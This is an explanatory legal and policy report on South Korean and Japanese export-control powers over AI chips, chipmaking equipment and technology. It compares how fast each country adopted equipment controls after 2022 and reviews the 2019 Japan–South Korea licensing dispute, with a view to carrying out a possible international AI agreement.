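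The Act covers technology transfers from South Korea to a foreign country, and from a South Korean national to a foreigner, wherever either is located. The Decree specifies which of these transfers need a permit. A company counts as a national of the country under whose law it was established. The South Korean subsidiary of an American chip company is therefore a South Korean national, and would be transferring technology to a foreigner if it shared a design with its parent.

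Japan's rule depends mainly on residence. If a German engineer had worked at an SK hynix factory in Japan for ten years, the company could normally share listed technology with the engineer without a licence. Under the South Korean Act, the same engineer working in South Korea would still be a foreigner. This makes the South Korean rule stricter for companies with international staff. It also raises the question of whether an exporter needs a permit when the recipient also has South Korean nationality. *The scope of export that requires permission under the Foreign Trade Act* (Hyung, 2020) discusses this question and whether government ministries need permits for their own exports.

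The Decree defines the export of electronic goods in terms of residents and non-residents, while the Act's rule on technology refers to nationals and foreigners. Whether transferring a particular file counts as an export could therefore depend on whether the ministry treats the file as software or as technology.

### Situational permits

A situational permit is South Korea's catch-all control. Under the 2016 text, an exporter needs one for an unlisted item if they know that the buyer intends to use it for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. They also need one if they suspect this based on one of the Act's twelve warning signs, such as a buyer who declines installation and training, or goods unrelated to the buyer's business.

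The thirteenth ground matters most for an AI agreement. It lets the minister announce further cases that need a permit because of "any change in international situations" or a sudden threat to national security. On a strict reading, this only adds another warning sign, and the underlying concern must still be weapons of mass destruction. But Article 20 refers to items that need a permit under the thirteenth ground, so the ground is evidently meant to be used for lists of goods.

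In March 2022 the government amended the Notice to require approval for exports of 57 unlisted items to Russia and Belarus, according to Kim's *Export Controls on '57 Non-Strategic Items' to Russia and Belarus*. A 2024 amendment added 243 more, bringing the total to 1,402. The additions include metal-cutting machines, optical components and sensors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Russia Tightens Export Controls... Military-Use Possible Items Must Obtain Permission*. The government in principle prohibited exports of the new items, but let companies apply for a permit if they had signed a contract by 8 September or were supplying their own subsidiaries.

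Many of these goods seem to be on the list because they are useful for conventional warfare, so the ministry has either read the reference to weapons of mass destruction loosely or relied on some indirect connection. It could make a similar argument about AI hardware, since a common worry is that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons. The argument would be weaker for an agreement about loss of control over AI, and weaker still for ordinary products such as servers. An exporter who lost business because of such a rule would have a reasonable case in court.

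The minister can also act against particular buyers. According to Chambers, an exporter needs a permit to deal with a Restricted End-User, which includes anyone the minister considers to need extra scrutiny for reasons of peace or national security. The standard doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction. If a company in a non-party state was training a model that an agreement prohibited, naming it a Restricted End-User would probably be easier to defend than controlling every server it might buy.

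### Transit, brokering and revocation

Article 23 extends the controls to goods that only pass through South Korea. The Decree specifies who needs a permit to move strategic items through a South Korean port or airport, or to transfer them between ships there. The same rule covers unlisted items that would need a situational permit.

The minister can also order a carrier to stop moving goods until the authorities have checked that the export is lawful. In urgent cases, the minister can have officials stop the goods directly. This power is narrower than Japan's one-month emergency suspension. It exists to prevent illegal exports, so the minister cannot use it to hold up lawful shipments of an unlisted chip while preparing a new rule. The stoppage must also be as short as possible.

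South Korea is stricter than Japan about brokering. Article 24 requires a permit to arrange the sale of a strategic item from one foreign country to another, with exceptions that include goods already licensed for export by a country that follows the principles of the export control regimes. A South Korean trading house, unlike a Japanese one, would generally need a permit to arrange a sale of listed AI chips between two foreign countries if the exporting country had not licensed them.

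Permits issued before an AI agreement enters into force could be hard to revoke. Article 24-3 lets the authorities revoke a permit if the exporter obtained it by fraud or if the international situation changes, for example because of war, terrorism or concern about the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A new AI treaty would not obviously count as such a change. If South Korea expected an agreement, the ministry could avoid the problem by issuing short-term permits or making permits conditional on future rules.

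### The treaty clauses

Articles 5 and 11 let the minister restrict or prohibit trade for reasons other than the control list. Both cover imports and exports of "goods, etc.", which under the Act includes electronic goods and the services that the Decree lists. In Japan, exports of goods and exports of services come under separate treaty clauses with different penalties.

The table shows the grounds that matter most for an AI agreement. "Investigation" means the factual inquiry that the Decree requires before some measures under Article 5.

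| Provision | Ground | Treaty or international law needed? | Investigation first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(4) | Performing duties to maintain international peace and security | Yes | No |
| Article 5(4-2) | Harm to trade from drastic changes caused by international cooperation for peace | No | Yes |
| Article 5(5) | Protecting human life, health and safety, or the environment | No | Yes |
| Article 11(1)1 | Fulfilling treaty obligations | Yes | No |
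| Article 11(1)6 | Other trade and industrial policy needs set out in the Decree | No | No |

Article 5(4) is the closest match to an agreement about dangerous AI. The minister has to consult other central agencies and publish the measure, but can skip the investigation, which may take up to a year. However, the article refers to duties under "treaties on trade". The parts of an AI treaty about chip exports should qualify, but the parts about training runs might not. Article 11(1)1 has no such restriction, so it is the safer basis for a treaty that covers several subjects.

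Article 11 also lets the minister limit the quantity, price or specifications of what companies trade, and the regions they trade with. If an agreement gave each country a quota of AI chips, this power would fit it better than deciding on permits one at a time. Approvals last for a year unless the minister sets another period. The ministry has made very little use of its power to restrict imports. In April 2021, aircraft parts were the only item on its list of import restrictions, according to the WTO's *Korea, Republic of Member profile*.

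Both treaty grounds refer to treaties concluded and promulgated under the constitution, and to generally accepted international law. This seems to exclude a joint statement or communiqué that the signatories don't consider binding. Japan's Act has similar wording about treaties but adds a separate ground for contributing to international efforts towards peace. South Korea has no equally simple alternative. The grounds in Articles 5(4-2) and 5(5) don't require a treaty, but the investigation would slow ministers down.

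The government's practice suggests a broader reading. Chambers reports that South Korea uses Article 5 to control trade in rough diamonds under the Kimberley Process, a scheme meant to keep armed groups from financing themselves with diamonds. The Kimberley Process is a political arrangement, not a treaty. However, the UN Security Council has endorsed it and might not endorse an AI agreement, so the precedent is helpful but not conclusive.

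Most other uses of Article 5 concern particular countries, including Libya, Somalia and South Sudan. These rules are in the notice on special trade measures, to which the ministry can also add technical lists. In April 2023, the ministry proposed adding 77 items that North Korea could use to build satellites, partly to stop them from arriving through third countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Control Exports of North Korean Satellite-Related Items from Next Month*.

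Article 11(1)6 may be the most useful provision for an agreement that is only political. It lets the president add grounds for restricting trade by amending the Decree, provided that trade or industrial policy requires them. A ground such as "cooperation with other countries on the safe development of AI" might qualify if the government could show a benefit to industry, such as continued access to American chips. It would seem more doubtful if the only aim were to prevent a catastrophe.

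A binding treaty would also help the minister collect information. Under Article 9, the minister can request data from companies and public agencies to carry out a treaty concerning trade. This power could support a register of advanced chips. Unlike Japan's reporting power, it doesn't require the company to have taken part in a transaction that the Act covers. But the article provides only for requests, and it prohibits officials from passing on business secrets without the company's consent. Sending the register to an international body would therefore require consent or a clear rule in the treaty, which would have the force of domestic law.

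### Licensing bodies and exporters' duties

The trade ministry licenses dual-use items, the Defence Acquisition Program Administration licenses military items, and the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission handles nuclear items. The trade ministry would license nearly all the chips, equipment and software relevant to an AI agreement.

An exporter who isn't sure whether a product is on the list can ask for an official classification. The ministry can delegate this work to a specialised body, currently the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry. The 2024 amendment gave the agency its present name and a role in developing trade security policy. The amendment also let the authorities inspect classification results to detect unlicensed exports. An AI agreement with new technical thresholds would give the agency a lot of work, because companies would want to know whether each product was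 above or below them.

Companies with good internal controls can become "self-compliance traders" under Article 25. The ministry lets them manage part of the process in return for regular reports, and it can withdraw the status if they export without a permit intentionally or through gross negligence. All traders must keep their classification and permit documents for five years.

The July 2026 draft would write some further duties into the Notice. Until now exporters have accepted them by signing an undertaking with each permit application. The draft abolishes the form and puts its contents into a new Article 18-3. BKL describes three duties:

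1. Before applying, the exporter has to verify the identities of the purchaser, the ultimate consignee and the end user.
2. If doubts arise about who any of them is, or what they will do with the item, the exporter has to suspend all exports to them and consult the licensing authority. This applies even after the sale is complete.
3. If a customer asks for consent to resell or re-export the item, the exporter has to consult the authority before answering.

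BKL expects little change in exporters' daily work, because the duties are the same as before. For an AI agreement, the second and third could partly help to keep track of chips after export. However, an exporter has to react to suspicious signs but doesn't have to look for them, and a chip can move between data centres without anyone asking the manufacturer.

The ministry could try to add a duty to report the location of exported chips by amending Article 18-3 again. A condition on each permit would probably be easier to enforce. The Decree has an article on conditional permits, and the 2024 amendment introduced penalties for breaking the conditions.

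### Penalties

Exporting without a license carries a maximum penalty of seven years in prison or a fine of five times the value of the goods if the exporter aimed to help controlled items spread internationally. Without that aim, the maximum is five years or three times the value. The same limits apply to breaking the terms of a permit or obtaining one by fraud, according to Chambers.

South Korea therefore punishes most unlicensed exports of dual-use goods less severely than Japan does. A company that sold a chip-bonding machine for the equivalent of 2 billion yen without a permit could be fined up to 6 billion yen in South Korea and up to 10 billion in Japan. But South Korea is stricter about breaches of permit conditions, for which the Japanese maximum is three years in prison even under the security power. This makes South Korean law the better basis for tracking exported chips, at least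 on paper.

Actual sentences are often much lighter. Yulchon's *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026), an update from another law firm, finds that courts frequently impose fines or suspended sentences even in large cases. The authorities can also act without a conviction. For less serious violations, they issue warnings or order the exporter to attend training. For more serious ones, they can restrict a company's exports of strategic items for up to three years.

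Enforcement has increased. The Korea Customs Service set up a task force on trade security in February 2025 and a permanent investigation division a year later. From January to May 2026 it detected violations worth 770.3 billion won, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). Illegal exports of strategic items made up nearly a third of that amount. Some exporters had shipped newly listed items without realising that they now needed a permit. If the ministry changed its list quickly to carry out an AI agreement, more exporters would probably make the same mistake, at least in the first months.

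## How fast did each country follow the 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment?

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers American controls on dual-use exports, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It revised the equipment rules a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Under the original rules, a Chinese factory that lost its American supplier could often turn to a Japanese or Dutch one. According to Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, China had for years bought over 60% of its chipmaking equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

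The US government therefore asked both countries for similar restrictions, and the three reached an understanding in late January 2023. None of them appears to have published its text. On 14 February a reporter asked Japan's trade minister, Nishimura Yasutoshi, whether joining in would hurt Japan, since China had accounted for 33% of Japanese equipment sales in fiscal 2021. He answered that Japan had not decided on any tighter controls, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023).

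Japan's METI published a draft rule 45 days later. It covered 23 types of equipment and came into force 114 days after publication. South Korea still had no comparable controls in December 2024, and it proposed its own version of much of Japan's list only in July 2026.

### Japan's 114 days

METI published the draft ordinance on 31 March 2023, closed the comment period on 29 April, issued the final version on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July. It took 53 days to turn the draft into law and gave exporters another 61 days to prepare. Caixin's *Japan Chip Export Curbs to Take Effect in July* (2023) calls those 61 days a public awareness period. METI needed only an ordinance because the cabinet's table already had a heading for semiconductor manufacturing equipment.

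METI chose the length of that second wait. In a package from 14 November 2025, a change to the entry on spray dryers took effect the next day, while most of the other list changes took effect after three months, according to METI's summary. Exporters of newly listed machines need time to check their products against the specifications and apply for licences. Without that time, some would have to halt shipments they had already promised. But in an emergency, METI could shorten this wait enough to cut the 114 days roughly in half, without shortening the public consultation.

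### What the 23 items cover

Eleven of the 23 entries cover machines that deposit thin films on a wafer. Four cover lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern with light. Three cover etching, three cover cleaning, one covers heat treatment, and one covers inspecting masks, the stencils that carry the pattern. According to METI's overview of the change, the ordinance also covers software designed for using the machines and, through existing provisions, the technology for designing or making them.

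The entry on lithography machines shows how much a single specification can do. In the translation by Nakagawa and colleagues, it applies to machines with a light source of 193 nanometres or more if

0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. It can't exceed 1 in air, but it reaches about 1.35 in immersion machines, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres, the formula gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 for an immersion machine, which needs a licence. It gives 51.9 for a dry machine with an aperture of 0.93, which doesn't. Although the formula has no term for immersion, only immersion machines can meet it at this wavelength.

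Another entry covers wet etching equipment that dissolves silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Chipmakers need this equipment for the newest transistors, to remove layers of silicon-germanium while leaving the thin sheets of silicon between them intact. A further entry covers coater/developers for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns. Tokyo Electron dominates the market for these coater/developers, so METI was restricting one of Japan's strongest products.

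Nishimura said that Japan was not falling into line with the American rules and that its measure was different. This was at least partly true. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) compares the two countries' controls on deposition machines. One of Japan's eleven entries covered 95% or more of what the corresponding American entry did, and the other ten had no American counterpart. The comparison understates the reach of the American rules, which also restricted exports according to what the buyer would make, but it shows that METI did more than copy the American list.

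### A rule for every country

The ordinance requires a licence for exports to all destinations and names no country. According to CISTEC's record of the press conference, Nishimura said that the measure was not directed at any particular country and was not an embargo, and that METI might approve exports that posed no risk of military use. But the headline of Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) says that METI had exports to China in mind. On 23 May, the day METI issued the final text, the Chinese commerce ministry called the controls an abuse and urged Japan to drop them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023).

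Japan had good reasons to leave China out of the text anyway. A control on China alone would probably have needed a Cabinet Order. A worldwide rule also makes it harder to send a machine to China through a third country, and it let Nishimura present the measure as ordinary security policy while Japanese companies were selling a third of their equipment to China.

METI's circular on bulk licences lets exporters use simpler general licences for 42 destinations. According to CISTEC, METI drew up the list by taking the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, removing Russia and Japan itself, and adding Taiwan and Singapore. South Korea is therefore on the list, but about 160 countries, including China, are not.

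For an individual licence, an exporter has to submit documents such as the contract, an end-use certificate and drawings of the plant layout, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. These show METI where in a Chinese factory the machine is supposed to go. METI has less control after export than the American authorities would, because the Japanese rules do not require a new licence when the buyer re-exports the machine from the first destination, although METI can require the exporter to report it.

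Japan controls the technology to design or make the 23 items more strictly than the machines themselves. According to Nakagawa and colleagues, the only bulk licence available for this technology is tied to one regular customer, even if the recipient is American. The stricter rule makes sense because a country that gets the designs may not need to buy the machines again.

### Licences and sales in China

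METI doesn't appear to have published how many licences it has granted or refused for the 23 items. It may be refusing most applications from advanced Chinese factories, or approving most of them with conditions. Either would be consistent with what Nishimura said in 2023.

The sales figures are clearer, though they only give totals. Sales in China by the five large Japanese equipment makers in Nikkei's figures did not fall until the year to March 2026, although the controls had been in force for most of the year to March 2024 and all of the following year. Nishimura had predicted a limited effect on companies, and he seems to have been right about total revenue.

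This does not mean that the controls failed, because they cover only advanced equipment. A Chinese factory making ordinary chips can still buy most of what it needs, so total sales could keep rising even if the controls kept every listed machine out of China. The controls could also reduce sales later by giving Chinese chipmakers a reason to switch to domestic suppliers. Those suppliers were gaining market share in the same years, but they had plenty of state support and would probably have gained some share without the controls.

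Japan and the Netherlands both let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories even when the companies could no longer sell the same machines there, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. This is a gap in the controls because chipmaking machines need frequent maintenance, and the machines China bought before July 2023 are worth a lot more with Japanese engineers to service them.

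### Beyond the regimes

Until 2023, Japan had put into domestic law only the restrictions that appeared on multilateral control lists, according to *Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*. METI described the new controls as supplementing Wassenaar, and Nishimura promised to work in parallel to add them to the Wassenaar list. That was unlikely to happen soon because Russia could block any addition.

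In June 2021, METI's advisory panel had already recommended more cooperation among like-minded countries, and CISTEC regards the 2023 ordinance as the first step in carrying this out. METI's officials therefore had a recommendation to rely on when the Americans asked, which saved them the time of settling the principle first.

METI has since treated controls outside the regimes as a normal part of its work. Its slides, *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2024), distinguish these from controls agreed in the regimes. Japan revised 15 items on 1 February 2024 to follow regime agreements, and on 8 September it added four items of its own to strengthen controls on advanced technology.

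The September round began with a draft on 26 April 2024, two days after METI's panel published its interim report. The new items were quantum computers, chips that work at extremely low temperatures, electron microscopes for imaging chips, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, the newest type. METI also revised the thresholds in seven of the 23 equipment entries, including the one for immersion lithography. According to METI's slides, it did so after reviewing other countries' latest controls, so that companies would compete on equal terms. In the consultation documents that CISTEC quotes, METI added that several countries had already taken similar measures. METI issued the final ordinance on 8 July, and it took effect on 8 September, 135 days after the draft.

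The 2025 round was much larger. According to METI's overview, it added equipment for etching the vertical connections through a chip, inspecting wafers for defects, measuring how accurately layers line up, and printing patterns with a physical stamp. It also added equipment for upgrading lithography machines, which closes a loophole, since a customer could otherwise buy an older machine and improve it later. The round also covered advanced chips and several kinds of chip design software. CISTEC reported that METI took comments from 31 January to 1 March. The cabinet issued its order on 28 March, METI followed with the ordinance on 3 April, and both took effect on 28 May.

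Parts of this round closely resemble the rules the United States announced on 2 December 2024, which added heat-treatment and measurement equipment, among other things. The Dutch government also expanded its list, from eight types of equipment in 2023 to 12 from September 2024 and 27 under the amendment it announced in early 2025, according to a South Korean institute's count in Asia Business Daily.

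METI's most recent list changes took effect on 14 February 2026. They revised the specifications for chips but, going by METI's summary, added no chipmaking equipment.

### South Korea's delay

South Korea, another American ally with a large chip industry, appears not to have adopted similar controls in 2023. On the day Japan published its draft, the trade ministry in Seoul announced no controls, but assessed how Japan's would affect South Korean companies that buy Japanese machines. It expected minimal impact, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Strengthens Semiconductor Equipment Export Restrictions*. The ministry promised to consult with Japan and to study the Japanese list for ways to make South Korea's equipment industry more competitive.

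The American rules of 2 December 2024 also covered some foreign machines under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. The United States exempted Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries from certain licence requirements for equipment, but not South Korea (The Korea Times, 2024). South Korea was left out because it had not yet adopted equipment controls at the American level, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls*. A South Korean company selling a listed machine to China might therefore need an American licence where a Japanese competitor needed only a Japanese one.

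Four days later, on 6 December, the trade ministry announced a draft Public Notice with 21 additional items. It can hardly have written the draft in four days, so the American rules probably didn't cause it, though they may have prompted the ministry to finish it quickly. Comments closed on 26 December, after the legal minimum of 20 days. According to Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea*, the notice took effect on 28 February 2025, 84 days after the announcement. The National Assembly impeached the president during that time, so a rule that needs only a minister's approval can evidently go ahead during a political crisis.

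It is less certain when South Korea's equipment entries took effect. The entries outside the regimes, numbered 3B901 to 3B904, were on the list by July 2026, when the ministry proposed to renumber them. They most likely came from the February 2025 notice, because it adopted controls that many other countries already had. However, none of the ministry's examples reported by The Asia Business Daily was chipmaking equipment, so the ministry could have added some or all of the equipment entries in a later notice.

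Even these entries apparently left out much of what Japan controls. According to BKL, the additions in the July 2026 draft include EUV pellicles (protective covers for masks) and machines that deposit cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium, all of which have close counterparts in Japan's 2023 ordinance. If the ministry kept to its planned date of 1 September 2026, South Korea adopted these controls more than three years after Japan.

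South Korea may have waited for a legal reason. Until the Act's clause on comparable cooperation took effect in August 2024, the ministry had no clear basis for adopting a list that only three governments had agreed on. It announced its draft 107 days after the clause took effect. If officials thought they needed that clause, South Korea had to pass a law before it could do what METI had done by ordinance.

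But the law can't be the whole explanation, because the ministry had already stretched the Act in 2022 to control unlisted exports to Russia and Belarus. It had less reason to want controls on chipmaking equipment, since Samsung and SK hynix both make memory chips in China and need to bring equipment into their factories there. Few South Korean companies made the most advanced machines, as the ministry pointed out in December 2024, so the United States also had less reason to press Seoul than Tokyo or The Hague.

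### Time spent on procedure and on diplomacy

The table shows the number of days from the publication of each draft rule to the date the rule took effect. The triggers are partly inferred, since neither ministry names American rules as the cause.

| Round | Likely trigger | Draft | Comment period | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2023 | US rules of October 2022 and the three-country understanding | 31 March 2023 | 31 March to 29 April | 23 July 2023 | 114 |
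| Japan, 2024 | Regime discussions and other countries' revised controls | 26 April 2024 | From 26 April | 8 September 2024 | 135 |
| Japan, 2025 | US rules of December 2024 and regular list revisions | 31 January 2025 | 31 January to 1 March | 28 May 2025 | 117 |
| South Korea, 2024–25 | Controls already adopted by other countries | 6 December 2024 | 6 to 26 December | 28 February 2025 | 84 |
| South Korea, 2026 | Regime changes and comparable cooperation | 13 July 2026 | 13 July to 12 August | 1 September 2026 (planned) | 50 |

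Japan's procedure takes about four months, whether the change requires a Cabinet Order or only an ordinance. The 2025 round required a Cabinet Order because it created new headings, including one for cryogenic cooling equipment, but it took only three days longer than the 2023 ordinance. If an AI agreement covered machines that fit under no existing heading, involving the cabinet would therefore add little time, as long as the ministers agreed.

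South Korea's procedure is faster, mainly because exporters get less time to prepare. According to Global Trade Alert, the South Korean ministry published the 2025 notice on the day it took effect, whereas Japan's METI usually allows about two months. South Korean exporters could read the draft beforehand, but the short notice may have contributed to their accidental violations.

The time before the draft varies far more than the time after it. Japan's draft came 175 days after the American rules of October 2022, so Japan spent about 60% of the total time deciding what to do and 40% on procedure. South Korea's draft came in December 2024, 791 days after the same rules, and the procedure then took 84 days. If the law had let the South Korean ministry finish the procedure in a week, the controls would have arrived less than three months earlier, out of a total of 29 months.

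Japan got faster with practice. METI took about six months to publish a draft after the United States revised its rules in October 2023, and 60 days after the United States issued further rules in December 2024. The United States had exempted Japan from part of the December rules in advance, so officials had presumably discussed them beforehand, and the 60 days don't include that diplomacy. This is still encouraging for an AI agreement, because METI could publish a draft soon after governments sign if the technical annex is ready beforehand.

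In each of these rounds, however, allies agreed on measures aimed mainly at a target outside the group. An AI agreement would have to include China, the country that most wants to buy the machines, so the three allies' experience is weak evidence of how long it would take to agree on a list of them.

### American pressure to match

The United States may soon set a deadline for its allies. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of Congress. The bill aims to close gaps in controls on chipmaking equipment, according to the House sponsor's statement, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026). AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) reports that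 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

The bill would give allies with big chip industries, including Japan and the Netherlands, 150 days to bring their controls on China into line with American ones. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to apply US controls to their companies' equipment. The bill also covers all facilities of five Chinese companies: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the Senate version with a Democratic colleague. His office says the bill would cut them off from all foreign exports, servicing and technical support (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026).

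The MATCH Act has a real chance of passing. In late November, Congress was negotiating whether to attach it to the annual defence policy bill, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament this link had made adoption much more likely in the near term, and that removing it was the government's main priority. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China that committee members want in the same package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). It isn't clear whether he also endorses the MATCH Act.

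European governments have objected strongly. The Dutch trade minister said that "we will not simply be told what to do" and that the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce the act. The EU's trade commissioner argued that allies should agree on controls rather than have them imposed, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters reports. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that the Dutch and Japanese governments had both declined to comment on the bill. The Dutch have since objected publicly, but Japan does not seem to have done so.

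Japan would have to act faster than it has so far to meet a deadline of 150 days. Its fastest response, in 2025, took effect 177 days after the American announcement. Its three rounds took between 114 and 135 days from draft to taking effect, which would leave METI two to five weeks to decide on its position and write the specifications. METI would have to shorten the period it gives exporters to prepare, or hope that the United States accepted a published draft as progress. South Korea's procedures would leave it more time, but its record suggests that it would need most of that time to decide what to do.

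A harder problem is that the bill's restrictions apply to particular factories, while each entry on Japan's control list covers a type of machine. METI could refuse every licence for listed machines going to SMIC, but to stop unlisted ones it would need its catch-all controls, which require a concern about weapons or military use.

The bill could also hinder an AI agreement. ChinaTalk points out that if Congress wrote these controls into law, no future administration could undo them on its own. An American president who wanted to offer China access to some equipment in return for limits on AI training might then need Congress to change the law, regardless of what the Japanese and South Korean ministers could do.

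### Licensing equipment under an AI agreement

Commitment 2, to license exports of chipmaking equipment, needs no new legislation in either country. Japan already licenses much of this equipment and can add more in about four months. South Korea can add equipment in two or three months, but only if the agreement counts as comparable multilateral cooperation on export controls. Both governments have used these powers before, and neither would need a binding treaty to use them for this commitment.

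The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and requires an Executive Council to consent to each sale. Neither country's statute gives a foreign body a vote. Japan's cabinet could adopt a policy that METI will refuse any licence the Council opposes, much as its arms export policy for decades governed how METI used its licensing power. The South Korean ministry could try something similar within the Decree's criteria. In both countries the decision would legally remain the minister's, so a later government could drop the policy without changing the law.

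Export licences would still not cover sales within either country, and they cover only some servicing abroad. An engineer who takes listed software to a Chinese factory, or teaches the staff listed know-how, already needs a licence under Japanese law, but one who only replaces a worn part may not need one. METI could try to cover ordinary repairs under Article 25(6), the treaty clause on services, if the cabinet made the necessary order. The penalties for unlicensed repairs would be lighter than those for selling the machine without a licence.

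## How fast were the same powers used, and reversed, in other disputes?

Japan can move much faster than it did in 2023, when its controls on chipmaking equipment took 114 days. In 2019 METI tightened the licensing of three chip materials for South Korea three days after announcing the change. In 2022 Japan's first export bans on Russia took effect 20 days after the cabinet began approving them. Ministers can also undo such rules quickly. In 2023 METI relaxed the licensing of the same three materials on the day it announced the decision. Ministers could therefore undo an AI commitment within weeks if it was made by ordinance or notice, although the 2019 measures lasted almost four years.

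### The 2019 dispute

In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. The Japanese government protested that a 1965 treaty had already settled such claims. On 1 July 2019 METI announced two changes to export licensing for South Korea.

One change covered hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and photoresist, which South Korean companies need to make chips and displays. Exporters had been shipping these materials under bulk licences. From 4 July they needed an individual licence for each contract, according to Baker McKenzie's *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures* (2019). METI also moved the applications from its regional offices to headquarters. Because the materials were already on the control list, METI only had to amend four guidelines.

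The other change removed South Korea from Japan's list of trusted countries, then called white countries. The list is part of the Export Trade Control Order, so changing it required cabinet approval. METI accepted comments until 24 July, which made the comment period about a week shorter than the usual 30 days. The cabinet approved the amendment on 2 August, and it was due to be promulgated on 7 August and take effect on 28 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Abe Cabinet Approves an Amendment to the Export Trade Control Order* (2019). AFP (2019) reported that Japan had never dropped a country from the list before, and that the United States had urged its two allies to set aside their differences.

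The removal had less effect than many South Koreans feared. CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019) explains that exporters lost only the general bulk licence, which METI grants even to companies with fairly simple internal checks. Companies with stricter checks could still use another kind of bulk licence for most listed goods. Unlisted goods became subject to catch-all controls, but these seldom require a licence.

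METI said it had acted because of "inappropriate incidents" and because South Korea had not agreed to talks on export control. It refused to describe the incidents, saying that they concerned individual companies. CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) suggests some possible incidents. South Korean chipmakers had sent about 4,000 tons of hydrogen fluoride to China in 2018, mostly to their own factories, and CISTEC argues that sending Japanese material to China required a Japanese licence. The South Korean authorities had also found 156 unauthorised exports of sensitive goods since 2015. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) notes that the news media mostly saw the measures as retaliation for the court rulings.

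METI did not have to prove its case to anyone before acting. This freedom would help Japan carry out an AI agreement, but it might make partners worry that Japan would use the same controls as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

South Korea responded in kind on 12 August, when its industry minister announced a new category for countries that did not run their export controls in line with "international export control principles" (Chung and Yang, 2019, *South Korea to drop Japan from its fast-track trade 'white list'*). Japan was the only country in it. The ministry took comments from 14 August to 3 September and brought the amended Public Notice into force on 18 September, the day it published the text. It said 91% of the comments supported the change but did not say how many it had received (Asia News Network, 2019, *Japan officially removed from South Korea's whitelist*).

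South Korean exporters could now use blanket permits for Japan only under certain conditions, for instance if they had dealt with the same importer more than three times in two years. *Korea strips Japan of preferred trade partner status* (Nam, 2019) reported that the government denied it was responding to Japan and said it wanted to improve its export control system. According to WorldECR's *Japan questions South Korea on 'rationale' for countermeasures*, METI had warned that it would regard the change as "arbitrary and illegitimate" if South Korea did not explain its reasons. South Korea was making much the same complaint about Japan.

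The dispute soon spread beyond licensing. South Korea filed a complaint at the WTO and decided to end an agreement with Japan on sharing military intelligence, though it later suspended that decision.

### Effects on trade

Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell 83.7% by volume between June and July 2019, according to The Japan Times (2019). The drop lasted, which suggests that paperwork delays were not the only cause. Makioka and Zhang estimate that exports were 96.8% lower than they would have been without the controls. They find no similar fall for the other two materials.

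The control list probably explains most of this difference. It covers most of the hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking, but only the most advanced types of photoresist and polyimide. In December 2019 METI also allowed three-year bulk licences for some sales of photoresist.

METI announced the first licence on 8 August 2019, five weeks after the rule took effect. According to CISTEC, early applications took 30 to 40 days for advanced photoresist and 50 to 90 days for hydrogen fluoride gas. In October, the South Korean trade ministry said it had no reports of actual damage to production.

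But South Korean buyers began looking for other suppliers before they saw how METI would use its discretion. Younghoon Kim (2024) attributes this search to the uncertainty that Japan's announcement created, rather than to any actual restriction. The South Korean government announced 7.8 trillion won of investment over seven years in domestic production of strategic products, and output of all three materials rose, according to an earlier article by Makioka and Zhang. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 44% to 12% within a year, according to a South Korean engineering professor quoted by The Asia Business Daily.

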